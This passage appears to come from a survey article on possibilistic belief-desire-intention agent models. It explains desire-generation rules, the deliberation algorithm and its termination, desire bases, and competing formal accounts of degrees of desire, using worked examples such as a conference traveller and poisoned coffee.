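Rahwan and Amgoud's *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* (2006) also uses desire-generation rules, with beliefs and desires on the left and a desire on the right, in a system that decides by argument which desires to adopt and which plans to follow. Knowledge about how to achieve things goes into separate planning rules, which lead from steps to their result. *Notes from 'An Argumentation-based Approach for Practical Reasoning'* (2007), a reader's outline of the paper, lists the two kinds of rule under separate definitions. *A Constrained Argumentation System for Practical Reasoning*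 computes an agent's intentions in one step, but still distinguishes whether the current state of the world supports a desire from whether some plan would achieve it.

By that standard, R1 seems to belong in the planner. Dr. Gent wants a plane ticket only as a way of getting to the conference. If there were a convenient train, R1 would still make him desire the plane ticket, whereas a planner given only his desire to present the paper could compare the two. But intermediate desires can help an agent whose planner is limited. In another of van Riemsdijk's examples, a robot that carries cargo has plans for getting from the source to a waypoint and from the waypoint to the target, but none for the whole journey. It can use these plans if a rule gives it the goal of reaching the waypoint whenever it is at the source and has the goal of reaching the target.

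### "Always true" or "always false"?

R2 and R3 have no desire condition, but the notation has a place for one that must be filled. The 2010 paper fills it with ⊤, the formula that is true in every world, and the 2014 paper uses ⊥, the formula that is false in every world. Under the model's definition of desire, ⊤ blocks the rule, even though a condition that is always true seems to add nothing.

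J(⊤) is the utility of the worst possible world, because ⊤ is true in every world. An agent therefore desires ⊤ only to the extent that it would be satisfied whatever happened. Dr. Gent's utility is 0 in worlds where he doesn't pay, doesn't present the paper and lacks a ticket or a room, so J(⊤) = 0. The strength of R3 is the smaller of B(*a*) = 1 and J(⊤) = 0, which is 0. R2 fails in the same way, and R1 then fails because it needs the desire to present, so Dr. Gent desires nothing. The 2010 paper, however, reports that he desires to pay to degree 1 and to present to degree 0.75, which would be correct if the rules had no desire condition.

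Using ⊥ gives those answers. No world makes ⊥ true, so J(⊥) is the minimum of an empty set, which is usually set to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the rest of the model, in which a more specific formula never has a lower J than a less specific one. ⊥ entails every formula, so no formula is more specific, and J(⊥) should be at least as high as any other J. R3 then has strength min(1, 1) = 1, and R2 has strength min(0.75, 1) = 0.75.

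Belief conditions work the other way round, because B(⊤) = 1 and B(⊥) = 0:

| Formula | As the belief condition | As the desire condition |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | degree 1, so it has no effect | utility of the worst world, usually 0, so it usually blocks the rule |
| ⊥ | degree 0, so it blocks the rule | degree 1, so it has no effect |

The 2014 paper isn't quite consistent about this either. It states that every formula has degree 0 before the agent has applied any rules. Taken literally, that includes ⊥, so no conditional rule could ever take effect. But the first step of the worked example produces the desires to pay and to present, so the calculation must use J(⊥) = 1.

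The mistake can also produce a desire with the wrong degree instead of no desire. Suppose an agent desires the window open to degree 0.8 and shut to degree 0.5. The window is either open or shut in every world, so J(⊤) = 0.5. A rule with ⊤ as its desire condition therefore takes effect at half strength, even when the agent is certain of the belief condition.

The ⊤ in the 2010 paper probably came from van Riemsdijk's rules, where it is harmless because her goal conditions are either true or false of an agent, and ⊤ is true of every agent. The possibilistic model replaced that test with a degree of desire, so ⊤ no longer means "no condition". Anyone implementing the model could leave ⊤ out of a rule and set that rule's strength to B(β).

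### Who writes the rules

KOBDIG, a software project for demonstrating the possibilistic framework, generates an agent's desires from its beliefs and from rules that the user provides. Many other systems require more to be specified in advance. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) note that some agent programming frameworks include no way to adopt goals, so the agent receives its goals at start-up. Their own formal model doesn't specify how the agent adopts goals, but gives it an initial list of goals that it may adopt.

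They also point out that an agent may take on a goal because its owner or another agent asks it to. The possibilistic model can treat a request as new information. If a household robot comes to believe that its owner has asked for tea, a rule can give it the desire to bring tea. But the language has no variables, so the designer can't write "if the owner asks for something, desire to bring it" as a single rule, and has to write separate rules for tea, coffee and the newspaper. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi find it hard to think of applications that would need many rules, but a robot that takes requests may well be one.

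The model never revises the rules once the user has written them, because the belief change operator changes π but not R. If Dr. Gent goes to Lisbon and hates it, he will still want just as much to present his next accepted paper if his co-author drops out. The mental state contains both π and R, so one could in principle define an operator that also changes the rules, but da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi don't provide one.

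A designer can make a desire open to revision by adding a belief to the condition of the rule that generates it. For example, if *e* stands for "conferences are worth attending", R2 can be changed to *a* ∧ *q* ∧ *e*, ⊥ ⇒ *p*. If Dr. Gent starts out believing *e*, a miserable week at a conference in Lisbon can overturn that belief, and he then loses his desire to present the next paper. This only works for doubts that the designer foresaw, because the agent can't add conditions to its own rules.

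## Computing desires: the deliberation algorithm

Each rule only sets a minimum for the utility of certain worlds. To find the utilities themselves, the agent first needs to know how strongly each rule applies. The activation of a rule β, ψ ⇒ φ is its degree of belief in β or its degree of desire for ψ, whichever is smaller:

Deg(R) = min(B(β), J(ψ))

A rule with an empty desire condition has activation B(β), and an unconditional rule α ⇒ φ has activation α. The utility of a world is then the activation of the strongest rule whose conclusion is true there:

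u(ω) = the largest Deg(R) among rules whose conclusion holds in ω

A world where no rule's conclusion holds has utility 0. Activations are not added together, so a world that satisfies four rules gets no more utility than the most strongly activated of them gives it. Unlike π, which must give at least one world the value 1, u can be below 1 everywhere. For example, every world has utility 0 before the programme chair writes to Dr. Gent.

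These definitions seem circular. The utility of a world with a ticket and a room depends on the activation of R1, which depends on how much Dr. Gent desires to present the paper. The strength of that desire is the utility of the worst world in which he presents it, so he needs the utilities before he can calculate them.

The deliberation algorithm of da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi gets out of the circle by starting from a provisional answer and correcting it:

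1. Set the utility of every world to 0.
2. Compute the activation of every rule from the current utilities.
3. Compute a new utility for every world from those activations.
4. If any utility has changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The agent's beliefs stay fixed throughout, so it has to work out its degree of belief in each β only once.

### Dr. Gent's desires, pass by pass

The conclusions of Dr. Gent's three rules involve only four propositions: paying the fee (*r*), presenting (*p*), the ticket (*t*) and the room (*h*). His 256 worlds therefore fall into four groups, and the worlds in each group always have the same utility.

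| Kind of world | Worlds | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid | 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fee unpaid, he presents | 64 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fee unpaid, he doesn't present, has ticket and room | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fee unpaid, he doesn't present, lacks ticket or room | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pass, R3 has activation 1, because the agent is certain that the paper is accepted. R2 has activation 0.75, which is his degree of belief that the paper is accepted and Flaky is unavailable. R1 has activation 0, because it requires a desire to present, which he doesn't have yet.

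By the second pass, the worst world in which Dr. Gent presents has a value of 0.75. R1 now has activation min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, which raises the values of the 16 worlds in the third row. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Dr. Gent's desire to pay the registration has degree 1, and his desires to present and to have a ticket and a room each have degree 0.75.

He is certain that the worlds in the second row won't happen, since the organisers won't let him present without a paid registration. They still have utilities, and they are the reason J(*p*) is 0.75 and not 1. Deliberation uses π to find the degrees of belief in the rules' conditions, but it doesn't leave out the worlds that π excludes.

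His desire for a ticket alone stays at 0 because J(*t*) is the utility of the worst world with a ticket, and 16 of the 48 worlds in the last row have a ticket but no room. Another 16 have a room but no ticket, so J(*h*) is also 0. A designer who wanted Dr. Gent to desire each separately could split R1 into one rule for the ticket and one for the room. Both desires would then have degree 0.75, but so would the desire for a ticket without a room.

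### Why the algorithm always stops

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi report a proof that the algorithm terminates for any mental state. The argument needs two facts.

Utilities never fall from one pass to the next. They can't fall in the first pass, because they all start at 0. If a pass lowers no utility, the worst world for any formula is worth at least as much as before, so the agent desires every formula at least as much. Every rule's activation in the next pass is therefore at least as high, and so is every world's utility. The same reasoning applies to every later pass.

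Each utility can also take only a few values. Taking the smaller or larger of two numbers never produces a new number, so every utility is either 0 or a number that some rule supplied at the start, which is the rule's B(β), or its α if the rule is unconditional. With *n* rules, there are at most *n* + 1 such values. Dr. Gent's rules supply 1, 0.75 and 1, so each of his utilities must be 0, 0.75 or 1. Since a utility never falls and has only finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing.

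The number of passes is small too. The rules with at least a given activation, say 0.75, form a set. Whether another rule joins this set in the next pass depends only on which rules are already in it. If a pass adds no rule, no later pass will, so the set can grow at most *n* times. This holds for every activation level, so *n* passes are enough to settle all the utilities, and one more confirms that they have settled. Dr. Gent's three rules needed three passes out of a possible four.

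The proof depends on no rule testing for the *absence* of a desire. Van Riemsdijk's thirsty agent has rules for coffee and tea that do test for this, so the procedure would never reach a stable set of goals. The agent would have both goals after the first pass, neither after the second and both again after the third.

### Desires that support only each other

Suppose Dr. Gent has two more rules. If he desires to go to the conference dinner, he desires a new suit, and if he desires a new suit, he desires to go to the dinner. Neither rule depends on what he believes or doubts.

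If all utilities start at 0, he desires neither a suit nor a dinner, so both rules have activation 0 and the utilities stay at 0. Other utilities also fit the definitions. If every world with a suit or a dinner were worth 0.6, he would desire each to degree 0.6, so both rules would have activation 0.6 and those worlds would be worth 0.6. The same is true of any other number from 0 to 1. Because it starts from 0, the algorithm finds the lowest utilities consistent with the rules.

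He might also have a reason to go to the dinner that comes from outside the loop. He desires to go if he believes that his old supervisor will be there, and he believes this to degree 0.4. The first pass gives him a desire of 0.4 for the dinner, and the second gives him a desire of 0.4 for the suit. In the third pass, the suit supports the dinner to degree 0.4, which the dinner already had, so the loop spreads the desire without strengthening it.

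If he then learns that the supervisor isn't coming, he deliberates again from 0 and loses both desires. Had he started from his previous utilities, the desires for the suit and the dinner would have kept each other at 0.4 indefinitely, even though no other reason for them remained. This is a practical argument for recomputing desires from scratch whenever beliefs change, even though it repeats a lot of work. The starting point doesn't affect the result for Dr. Gent's original three rules, because they contain no loop.

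In general, only rules without a desire condition can be active in the first pass. Every desire therefore depends on at least one such rule, and an agent whose rules all have desire conditions desires nothing. This seems right for a program that has to justify its actions, but less obviously right for people, who sometimes keep wanting something long after their original reason has gone. To model such a person, a designer would have to give the desire its own unconditional rule.

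### A list of desires in place of the worlds

Checking every world is practical when there are 256, but 50 propositions give about a quadrillion, which is far too many. In 2014, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi replaced the table of utilities with a desire base, a list of formulas, each with a degree. The entry (*p*, 0.75) means that every world in which Dr. Gent presents is worth at least 0.75.

The desire base determines a world's utility, which is the highest degree among the base's formulas that are true in that world, or 0 if none are true. The belief base instead lowers a world's possibility according to the formulas that are false in it.

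The algorithm starts with an empty list. In each pass, it computes the activation of every rule from the current list and writes a new list of the rules' conclusions with those activations, leaving out any conclusion whose activation is zero. It stops when the list no longer changes. For Dr. Gent, the first pass produces (*p*, 0.75) and (*r*, 1), the second adds (*t* ∧ *h*, 0.75), and the third produces the same list again.

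Induction on the passes shows that both versions give the same utilities. The first version starts with every world at utility 0, and the list version does too because its list is empty. Suppose the two versions agree after some pass. They then assign the same degree to every desire, so they compute the same activations in the next pass. In the list version, a world's new utility is the highest degree among the listed formulas that are true there. Those formulas are the conclusions of the rules, and their degrees are the activations, so the first version computes the same utility. The two versions therefore agree after every pass.

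Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi say that a formula in the desire base should never have a lower degree than a less specific formula in it, but the list version of their algorithm doesn't enforce this. For example, an agent might have two unconditional rules, one giving degree 0.5 to a ticket and a room together and the other giving degree 0.9 to a ticket. The list then contains (*t* ∧ *h*, 0.5) and (*t*, 0.9). Every world with a ticket and a room has a ticket, so it has utility 0.9, and the agent desires the two together to degree 0.9. The equivalence proof still holds, because it concerns only the utilities of worlds. But a program that looked up the degree of *t* ∧ *h* in the list would return 0.5 instead of 0.9.

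### What it costs to grade a desire

A program therefore has to compute J from the whole list, even for formulas that aren't in it. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi divide the worlds into cells according to which listed formulas are true, which gives at most 2ⁿ cells for *n* formulas. The program finds the highest degree among the true formulas in each cell, then takes the lowest of these values over all cells compatible with the formula it is grading.

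Dr. Gent's three formulas give eight cells. The cell containing the worlds where none of the three is true has the value 0. Having a ticket is compatible with that cell, since he could have a ticket and no room, so J(*t*) = 0, as before. Paying the fee is compatible only with the four cells where *r* is true, all of which have the value 1.

The method takes about *n* × 2ⁿ entailment checks (tests of whether one formula follows from another), or 24 for Dr. Gent and about 21 million for an agent with 20 formulas in its desire base. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi expect the number of checks to be manageable in practice because agents will have few rules. They also note that some logics have infinitely many possible worlds, so a list is the only option for them. But the list doesn't always help in ordinary propositional logic. An agent with 20 propositions and 40 different desires has about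 a million worlds and, nominally, about a trillion cells.

The exponential number of checks seems avoidable, though. An agent desires a formula to degree α or more if the formula entails the disjunction of the listed formulas of degree α or more, meaning that every world in which it is true satisfies at least one of them. The program can start at the highest degree in the list and work downwards until this test succeeds. If it never succeeds, the degree is 0.

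For Dr. Gent, the algorithm tests at level 1 whether a formula entails *r*, and at level 0.75 whether it entails *r* ∨ *p* ∨ (*t* ∧ *h*). It makes both checks for presenting the paper (*p*) and for a ticket (*t*). Presenting the paper fails the first and passes the second, so J(*p*) = 0.75. A ticket fails both, so J(*t*) = 0.

This also corrects a slip in the 2010 paper. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi state there that Dr. Gent desires a formula to degree 0.75 exactly when it entails that the fee is unpaid and that he either presents or has a ticket and a room. Presenting the paper doesn't entail that the fee is unpaid, so J(*p*) couldn't be 0.75 under that condition, yet they correctly give J(*p*) = 0.75.

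Grading a desire this way takes at most one check for each different degree in the list, so a list of 20 formulas needs at most 20 checks. An agent with 20 rules needs at most 21 passes and grades 20 desire conditions in each, so the whole deliberation takes at most 8,400 checks, not counting those for its beliefs. Belief revision relies on the same kind of check, so computing desires need not be harder than revising beliefs.

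### KOBDIG and the published experiments

The KOBDIG software, written in Java, takes its name from knowledge, obligations, beliefs, desires, intentions and goals, although the possibilistic model has no separate component for obligations. Its page on the open-source hosting site SourceForge (*KOBDIG*, 2012) lists the project as registered in June 2012 and still under construction. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi print the code that revises the agent's beliefs, and screenshots in which a user enters a formula with a degree of trust and then sees the revised beliefs.

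Their published measurements, which used random messages, cover only that revision step. For deliberation, they give the bound on entailment checks and the example of Dr. Gent, but no running times or trials with larger sets of rules. In 2014, two years after KOBDIG's registration, they described their results on desires as a first step towards a practical implementation. There seems to be no published experiment on how KOBDIG computes desires.

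Some simulations use agents built on the possibilistic model, though it is unclear whether any ran on KOBDIG. *Using Trust and Possibilistic Reasoning to Deal with Untrustworthy Communication in VANETs* (Koster, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2013) simulates drivers who choose between a freeway and a slower side road. Their cars exchange messages about congestion over a VANET, a network that cars form by communicating directly with each other. A driver who wants the freeway to herself has a motive to report that it is jammed. Each agent works out how far to trust a report, revises its beliefs accordingly and picks a route.

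*Rich, Cognitive Agent Models for Socio-Economic Agent-Based Modeling* (Tettamanzi, 2016) summarises results in which 60 per cent of the agents lied whenever they thought it would benefit them. Lying reduced the overall flow of traffic. The liars did slightly better than they would have otherwise, while the honest drivers did far worse. Taking trust into account weakened the effect.

The driver scenario is a very limited test of deliberation. Tettamanzi's rule for the drivers is that an agent takes the side road if it believes the road is congested. The rule depends on beliefs but not on other desires, so the algorithm finds every desire in the first pass and the second only confirms them. The results depend on how the agents handle trust and revise their beliefs, and a plain if-then statement could have replaced the deliberation algorithm.

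Simulating cities might place greater demands on the algorithm. Tettamanzi describes a simulator for Bogotá, still in development in 2016, where households decide whether to rent or buy and developers decide where to build. *A new urban segregation-growth coupled model using a belief-desire-intention possibilistic framework* also applies such agents to the growth and segregation of cities. It reports only preliminary experiments on whether a decision-maker could use the model to follow changes as they happen.

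## What it means to desire something to a degree

After deliberating, Dr. Gent desires to degree 0.75 to present his paper. The philosophical paper *Dimensions of Desire Strength* discusses several things the strength of a desire can mean, including how intensely a person feels the desire, how highly she values its object, how far it moves her to act, how long it lasts and how often it returns. The possibilistic degree comes closest to value, since it depends only on how satisfying the agent finds certain worlds. It is a cautious measure of value, because J(φ) is the utility of the worst world in which φ is true.

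Suppose the traveller gives a trip to Athens a utility of 0.9 if the museum is open and 0.4 if it is closed. Her desire for Athens has degree 0.4, the satisfaction she can count on whether or not the museum is open. This explains the name "guaranteed possibility". If J used the best world instead of the worst, Athens would score 0.9, which she gets only if the museum is open.

Her desire for Athens with the museum open has degree 0.9, so adding a detail has strengthened the desire. Adding a detail can never weaken one. If φ entails ψ, the ψ-worlds consist of the φ-worlds and perhaps some others, so

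J(ψ) = min(J(φ), J(ψ ∧ ¬φ)) ≤ J(φ)

Adding any detail to a desire can only shrink the set of worlds that satisfy it, which can't lower the minimum over that set. So the traveller desires to go to Athens and break her leg at least as much as she desires to go to Athens.

### Poisoned coffee

Let *c* mean that an agent drinks the coffee in front of it and *x* that the coffee is poisoned. The agent has one unconditional rule, by which it desires *c* to degree 0.8.

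| World | A sensible ranking | Utility from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| drinks good coffee | best | 0.8 |
| leaves good coffee | middle | 0 |
| leaves poisoned coffee | middle | 0 |
| drinks poisoned coffee | worst | 0.8 |

The agent desires poisoned coffee to degree 0.8, as much as coffee. A designer can reproduce the sensible ranking by replacing the agent's rule with two more careful ones, one giving degree 1 to drinking coffee that isn't poisoned and the other giving degree 0.5 to not drinking. Drinking unpoisoned coffee then has utility 1, not drinking has utility 0.5, and drinking poisoned coffee has utility 0. But the degree to which the agent desires coffee is the utility of the worst world with coffee, so it can't desire coffee at all if it finds poisoned coffee worthless. It now desires *not* to drink coffee to degree 0.5.

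Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi derive similar desires for Dr. Gent: to present the paper although the organisers have rejected it (0.75), to present it without anyone having paid (0.75), to pay and not present (1), and to pay the registration for a rejected paper (1). They admit that some of these desires may look naive or impossible to fulfil, but call them legitimate and rational because anyone would want to present a paper without paying or despite a rejection.

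That is a fair reply for those two desires, since only the organisers' rules prevent them from being fulfilled, but it doesn't help with the last one. Few people want to pay a conference fee for a paper that nobody will let them present, yet Dr. Gent desires this as strongly as anything. He wants to pay *because* he believes the paper is accepted, but the rule's conclusion includes only the payment, so the desire extends to worlds where the paper isn't accepted.

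Such desires do little harm if the agent never acts on them. When it selects its goals, it discards desires for states that its beliefs rule out. Dr. Gent is certain that his paper is accepted, so he will never pursue anything that requires a rejection. *Bipolar Possibility Theory as a Basis for a Logic of Desire* has a similar notion of "realistic desire", which requires that the desired state be possible as well as satisfying.

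Checking desires against beliefs removes only the unrealistic ones, so it does not prevent the agent from desiring poisoned coffee. Suppose the agent with the simple rule becomes certain that the only cup available is poisoned. The worlds with good coffee are no longer possible, but the worlds in which it drinks the poison are, and they still have utility 0.8. Coffee is therefore a possible and strongly desired goal.

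### Bob's dates and Sally's husband

Two other examples that da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi used in 2010 concern combinations of desires. Bob wants to date Sue or Sally, but not both. If he has one rule for dating Sue and another for dating Sally, each of degree 1, every world in which he dates both has utility 1 as well. To leave those worlds out, he needs a rule for dating exactly one of them:

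| World | Two separate rules | One rule for exactly one date |
|---|---|---|
| Sue only | 1 | 1 |
| Sally only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

With the single rule, Bob fully desires to date exactly one of Sue and Sally, but his desires to date Sue and to date Sally each have degree 0. He also fully desires to date Sue but not Sally, and to date Sally but not Sue, because each is a more specific version of what he wants. If further rules led from each of these two desires to buying flowers for the woman he would date, he would want to buy flowers for both.

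Sally desires a rich husband to degree 0.7 and a handsome husband to degree 0.8. Since only the strongest rule counts, a husband who is both scores 0.8, the same as one who is handsome but not rich. Wealth adds nothing to a handsome husband's score, although Sally presumably cares about it. A separate rule for the combination could raise its score, but somebody would have to write one for each combination that matters.

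In their 2014 paper, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi changed their 2010 definition of the degree of a *set* of desires. The 2010 definition used the utility of the worst world in which every member of the set is true, which gives 0.8 for the set {rich, handsome}. They now use the lowest degree of any member, which gives 0.7. The single formula "rich and handsome" still has degree 0.8, so joining the two desires with "and" gives a different degree from listing them as a set.

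Under the 2014 definition, 0.7 is the degree to which Sally desires a husband who is rich *or* handsome, because the lower of J(φ) and J(ψ) always equals J(φ ∨ ψ). Adding a desire to a set can never raise the set's degree under this definition, whereas it could never lower it under the 2010 one. The set {coffee, poison} now has degree 0 for an agent that doesn't desire poison for its own sake, which is an improvement, but the single formula "poisoned coffee" still has as high a degree as before.

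### The case for guaranteed possibility

Despite the odd desires that strengthening leads to, Dubois, Lorini and Prade argue for it from ordinary examples in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*. Someone who would be satisfied with a cup of coffee or a cup of tea should be satisfied with a cup of coffee. For them, desiring something means finding it satisfactory or having a taste for it, and doesn't imply any plan to get it. A person who would enjoy either drink need not have the goal of drinking both.

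They also give a formal argument. They start from a relation "at least as desirable as" between propositions and require the following:

- A contradiction is strictly more desirable than a tautology.
- Any two propositions are comparable, and the relation is transitive.
- Nothing is more desirable than a contradiction.
- If ψ is at least as desirable as χ, then φ ∨ ψ is at least as desirable as φ ∨ χ.

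They prove that the only numerical measures that agree with such a relation are guaranteed possibility measures. The conditions involving contradictions make sense because desiring a contradiction here stands for desiring nothing, and an agent with no desires can't be dissatisfied.

The last two conditions already imply strengthening. A contradiction is at least as desirable as any ψ. Adding "φ or" to both sides makes φ at least as desirable as φ ∨ ψ, so any proposition is at least as desirable as a weaker one. The theorem therefore shows that guaranteed possibility is the right measure for someone who accepts strengthening, but it gives little reason to accept strengthening.

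In the remaining example, a guest who says she would like coffee or tea is usually offering her host a choice, and would be happy with either. "Coffee" is logically equivalent to "poisoned coffee or coffee that isn't poisoned", but a guest who asks for coffee isn't offering a choice between those two. The argument from the first case to the second works only if splitting a desire into alternatives always offers a choice.

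Dubois and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If Paul likes cheese and likes wine, he should like the two together at least as much as either alone, but not if the wine is corked. Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Desires*, had already tried to handle such cases. They concede that requiring every φ-world to be satisfying may be too strong, and instead read "in context φ, the agent desires ψ" as Δ(φ ∧ ψ) > Δ(φ ∧ ¬ψ), where Δ is the guaranteed possibility measure. They then look for the lowest utilities that satisfy all the comparisons.

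One of their abstract examples fits Bob. He prefers dating Sue to not dating her, and likewise with Sally, but if he is dating one of them, he would rather not date the other. The solution gives the highest utility to dating exactly one, a lower but positive utility to dating both, and 0 to dating neither. Bob now desires to date Sue and desires to date Sally, which he couldn't do with a single rule. But he can't consider dating both worse than dating neither, because a positive desire for each date always makes a world with both somewhat satisfying.

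The method also handles the coffee example, at least in part. Suppose an agent prefers drinking coffee in general but prefers not drinking it when it is poisoned. The method gives drinking coffee a low positive degree β and not drinking poisoned coffee a higher degree α. When the coffee is poisoned, both desires apply, and they conflict at level β. The method keeps only what lies above that level, so the agent desires not to drink.

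But the utilities make sense only within a context. Leaving a poisoned cup has utility α, and drinking good coffee has the lower utility β, so an agent that could choose between these worlds would get the most utility by poisoning the coffee and leaving it. Anyone who gave these utilities to a planner would have to stop it from comparing worlds across contexts. Dubois and colleagues describe their approach as preliminary.

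### Other meanings of desire

*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) defines an agent as desiring *p* if it prefers *p* to ¬*p*, other things being equal. Someone who wants coffee, for example, is usually comparing it with going without. More exactly, whenever two worlds differ only in basic propositions on which the truth of *p* depends, the world where *p* is true must be at least as good as the world where *p* is false. The desire is strict if the world where *p* is true is better in at least one such pair.

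The restriction to otherwise similar worlds is essential. Doyle and colleagues prove that if desiring *p* meant ranking every *p*-world at least as high as every other world, an agent with several independent desires could distinguish only whether all, some, or none of them were satisfied. The traveller would have to be indifferent between getting only Athens and getting both Athens and Oslo while losing her savings. Wellman and Doyle make a related point with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas, such as one where the monkey slips on a peel, are worse than some without.

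This definition doesn't make a desire stronger just because it is more specific. It also lets an agent desire two things together without desiring either separately. If Dr. Gent would most like to have both a ticket and a room, would next prefer to have neither, and would find either one alone a nuisance, he desires the pair but not the ticket or the room. The same is true of his possibilistic desires.

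With the sensible ranking of the four coffee worlds, the agent doesn't desire poisoned coffee, but unfortunately it doesn't desire coffee either. Drinking is better than not drinking when the coffee is good and worse when it is poisoned, and a single reversal rules out the desire. Wellman and Doyle discuss the same difficulty with a raincoat, which a person wants to wear in the rain but not otherwise. They suggest adding the qualification to the goal ("if it rains, I wear a coat"), replacing it with a more basic goal such as staying dry, or considering only outcomes in which it rains. The last suggestion suits coffee, because the agent does desire to drink it when we consider only the worlds where it is good.

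*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) considers only the best worlds. "Ideally B, given A" holds if B is true in all the most preferred worlds where A is true. Added conditions can therefore reverse a preference without contradiction. In Boutilier's example, a person ideally has coffee, but given that the urn is empty and coffee would take a while, ideally doesn't. Given that it is also late at night, the person again prefers coffee despite the wait.

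Boutilier's account handles the coffee case. The best of the four worlds is the one where the agent drinks good coffee, so ideally it drinks coffee. Given that the coffee is poisoned, ideally it doesn't. But Boutilier's ideals have the drawback of obeying weakening, which the possibilistic rules reject. If the agent ideally drinks coffee, then ideally it drinks coffee or loses its passport. Boutilier warns that bringing about something ideal usually isn't enough to reach one of the best worlds, so an agent that treated every such statement as an instruction could bring about a very bad outcome.

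Poison is also unusual, and a person who asks for coffee probably hasn't considered it. *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang et al., 2003) adds a second ordering of worlds, by how normal they are, and defines desire by comparing the most normal ones. An agent can then desire coffee because good coffee is better than none, since the comparison excludes poisoned cups. This seems close to what people mean by wanting a coffee. Under this definition, desire depends partly on what the agent considers normal, whereas J does not depend on how likely or normal a world is.

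In all these definitions, a desire is a statement about a ranking of worlds. *Utilitarian Desires* (Lang, van der Torre and Weydert, 2002) constructs the ranking from the desires by adding up gains for fulfilling them and losses for violating them. For example, if coffee adds 1 and being poisoned subtracts 10, good coffee scores 1, no coffee 0 and poisoned coffee −9. If each of Bob's dates adds 1 and seeing both women subtracts 5, dating both scores −3, which is worse than staying at home. Sally's husband can also gain from being both rich and handsome. But someone has to specify the size of each gain and loss, which the qualitative utilities were meant to make unnecessary.

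### Desires and aversions

The possibilistic model has a single scale from 0 to 1, and the designer has to decide what 0 means. If 0 means indifference, as Dubois and colleagues intend, nothing can rank lower, not even drinking poison. If 0 means the worst that can happen, ordinary states of affairs need values above 0 and the agent counts as desiring them, which is why the agent with the careful rules desired not drinking coffee.

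The model usually represents an aversion as a desire for the opposite, which also has a drawback. Suppose an agent desires coffee to degree 0.6 and has a strong aversion to illness, represented as a desire to stay healthy to degree 1. Every world in which it stays healthy then has utility 1, with or without coffee, so the agent has no reason to prefer a healthy day with coffee to one without.

Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, keep two scales. Each world has a degree of positive preference and a separate degree of rejection, and both use guaranteed possibility. An agent desires φ as much as it likes the least attractive φ-world, and rejects φ as much as it rejects the least objectionable φ-world. The coffee drinker can then desire coffee to degree 0.8 and reject poisoned coffee to degree 1:

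| | Desired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.8 | 0 |
| poisoned coffee | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent doesn't reject coffee in general, since some coffee isn't poisoned. Strengthening still applies, so the agent still desires poisoned coffee, but the second number gives it a reason to refuse the cup.

In an example from Casali and colleagues, María in Buenos Aires wants a relaxing holiday. She desires rafting to degree 0.6 and a mountain resort to degree 0.8, and rejects travelling more than 1,000 kilometres to degree 0.7. Her software agent calculates that she desires rafting in the mountains to at least degree 0.8. She raises this to 0.95 herself because she would like the combination much more than either part. The agent also calculates that she desires a distant mountain resort to degree 0.8 and rejects it to degree 0.7. The researchers see this as an accurate description of a mixed prospect,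 not a flaw. But the agent needs a further rule for weighing the two numbers to decide whether María should go.

They also show that an agent can consistently give a combination of two independent desires the degree *x* + *y* − *xy*. For Sally's husband, that would be 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.94, which is higher than the 2010 value of 0.8 or the 2014 value of 0.7 and probably closer to what Sally would say.

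### Changing what one desires

The agent that wanted its window both open (0.8) and shut (0.5) desires everything to at least degree 0.5, including poison. Casali and colleagues allow such opposite desires in their basic system and exclude them in an optional extension. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi also allow them, and say this is why utilities, unlike π, need no world with the value 1. But requiring such a world wouldn't prevent an agent from desiring both φ and ¬φ. To prevent that, some world must have the value 0.

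Dubois and colleagues impose that condition. An agent that acquires a new desire may then have to give up old ones, just as it may have to give up beliefs when it learns something. Their postulates for this process mirror the AGM postulates for belief, with "or" in place of "and", because desiring φ and desiring ψ amounts to desiring φ ∨ ψ. A desire set is a set of formulas that contains every more specific version of its members. The eight postulates require the following:

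- The result of a revision is a desire set (1) and contains the new desire (2).
- Revision adds no more than the new desire and what follows from it (3). If the agent didn't already desire the opposite, it adds all of this and gives up nothing (4).
- The agent ends up desiring everything only if the new desire is a tautology (5).
- Logically equivalent desires lead to the same result (6).
- Revising by φ ∨ ψ adds no more than revising by φ and then adding ψ (7). The two results are the same if the agent doesn't desire ¬ψ after the first step (8).

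When a new desire conflicts with old ones, the postulates don't determine which old desires the agent keeps, so Dubois and colleagues use degrees of desire. The agent adds the new desire to its list and finds the lowest utility that any world now has, which they call the level of unacceptability. It then keeps only the old desires that are stronger than this level.

Suppose someone desires a holiday by the sea to degree 0.8 and a new bicycle to degree 0.5, and then comes to desire, to degree 1, *not* to go to the sea. Worlds with a seaside holiday have utility 0.8 and the rest have utility 1, so the level is 0.8. The person loses the desire for the sea, as they should, but also loses the unrelated desire for the bicycle. They would have kept that desire if its degree had been 0.9. Dr. Gent lost his belief in the rumour about the hotels in much the same way when Flaky changed his mind.

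In a later, longer account, *The Strength of Desires* (2017), Dubois and colleagues still measure desire by guaranteed possibility and insist on separating desires from goals. They expect goal revision to resemble belief revision, because having two goals amounts to having the goal of achieving both.

Their operator doesn't fit easily into the rule-based model because it revises desires directly, whereas da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's agent recomputes its desires from its beliefs and rules. If the holidaymaker's desire for the sea came from a rule, the desire would return at the next deliberation after being removed, unless the relevant belief or the rule had changed.

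## Can the strength of a belief set the strength of a desire?

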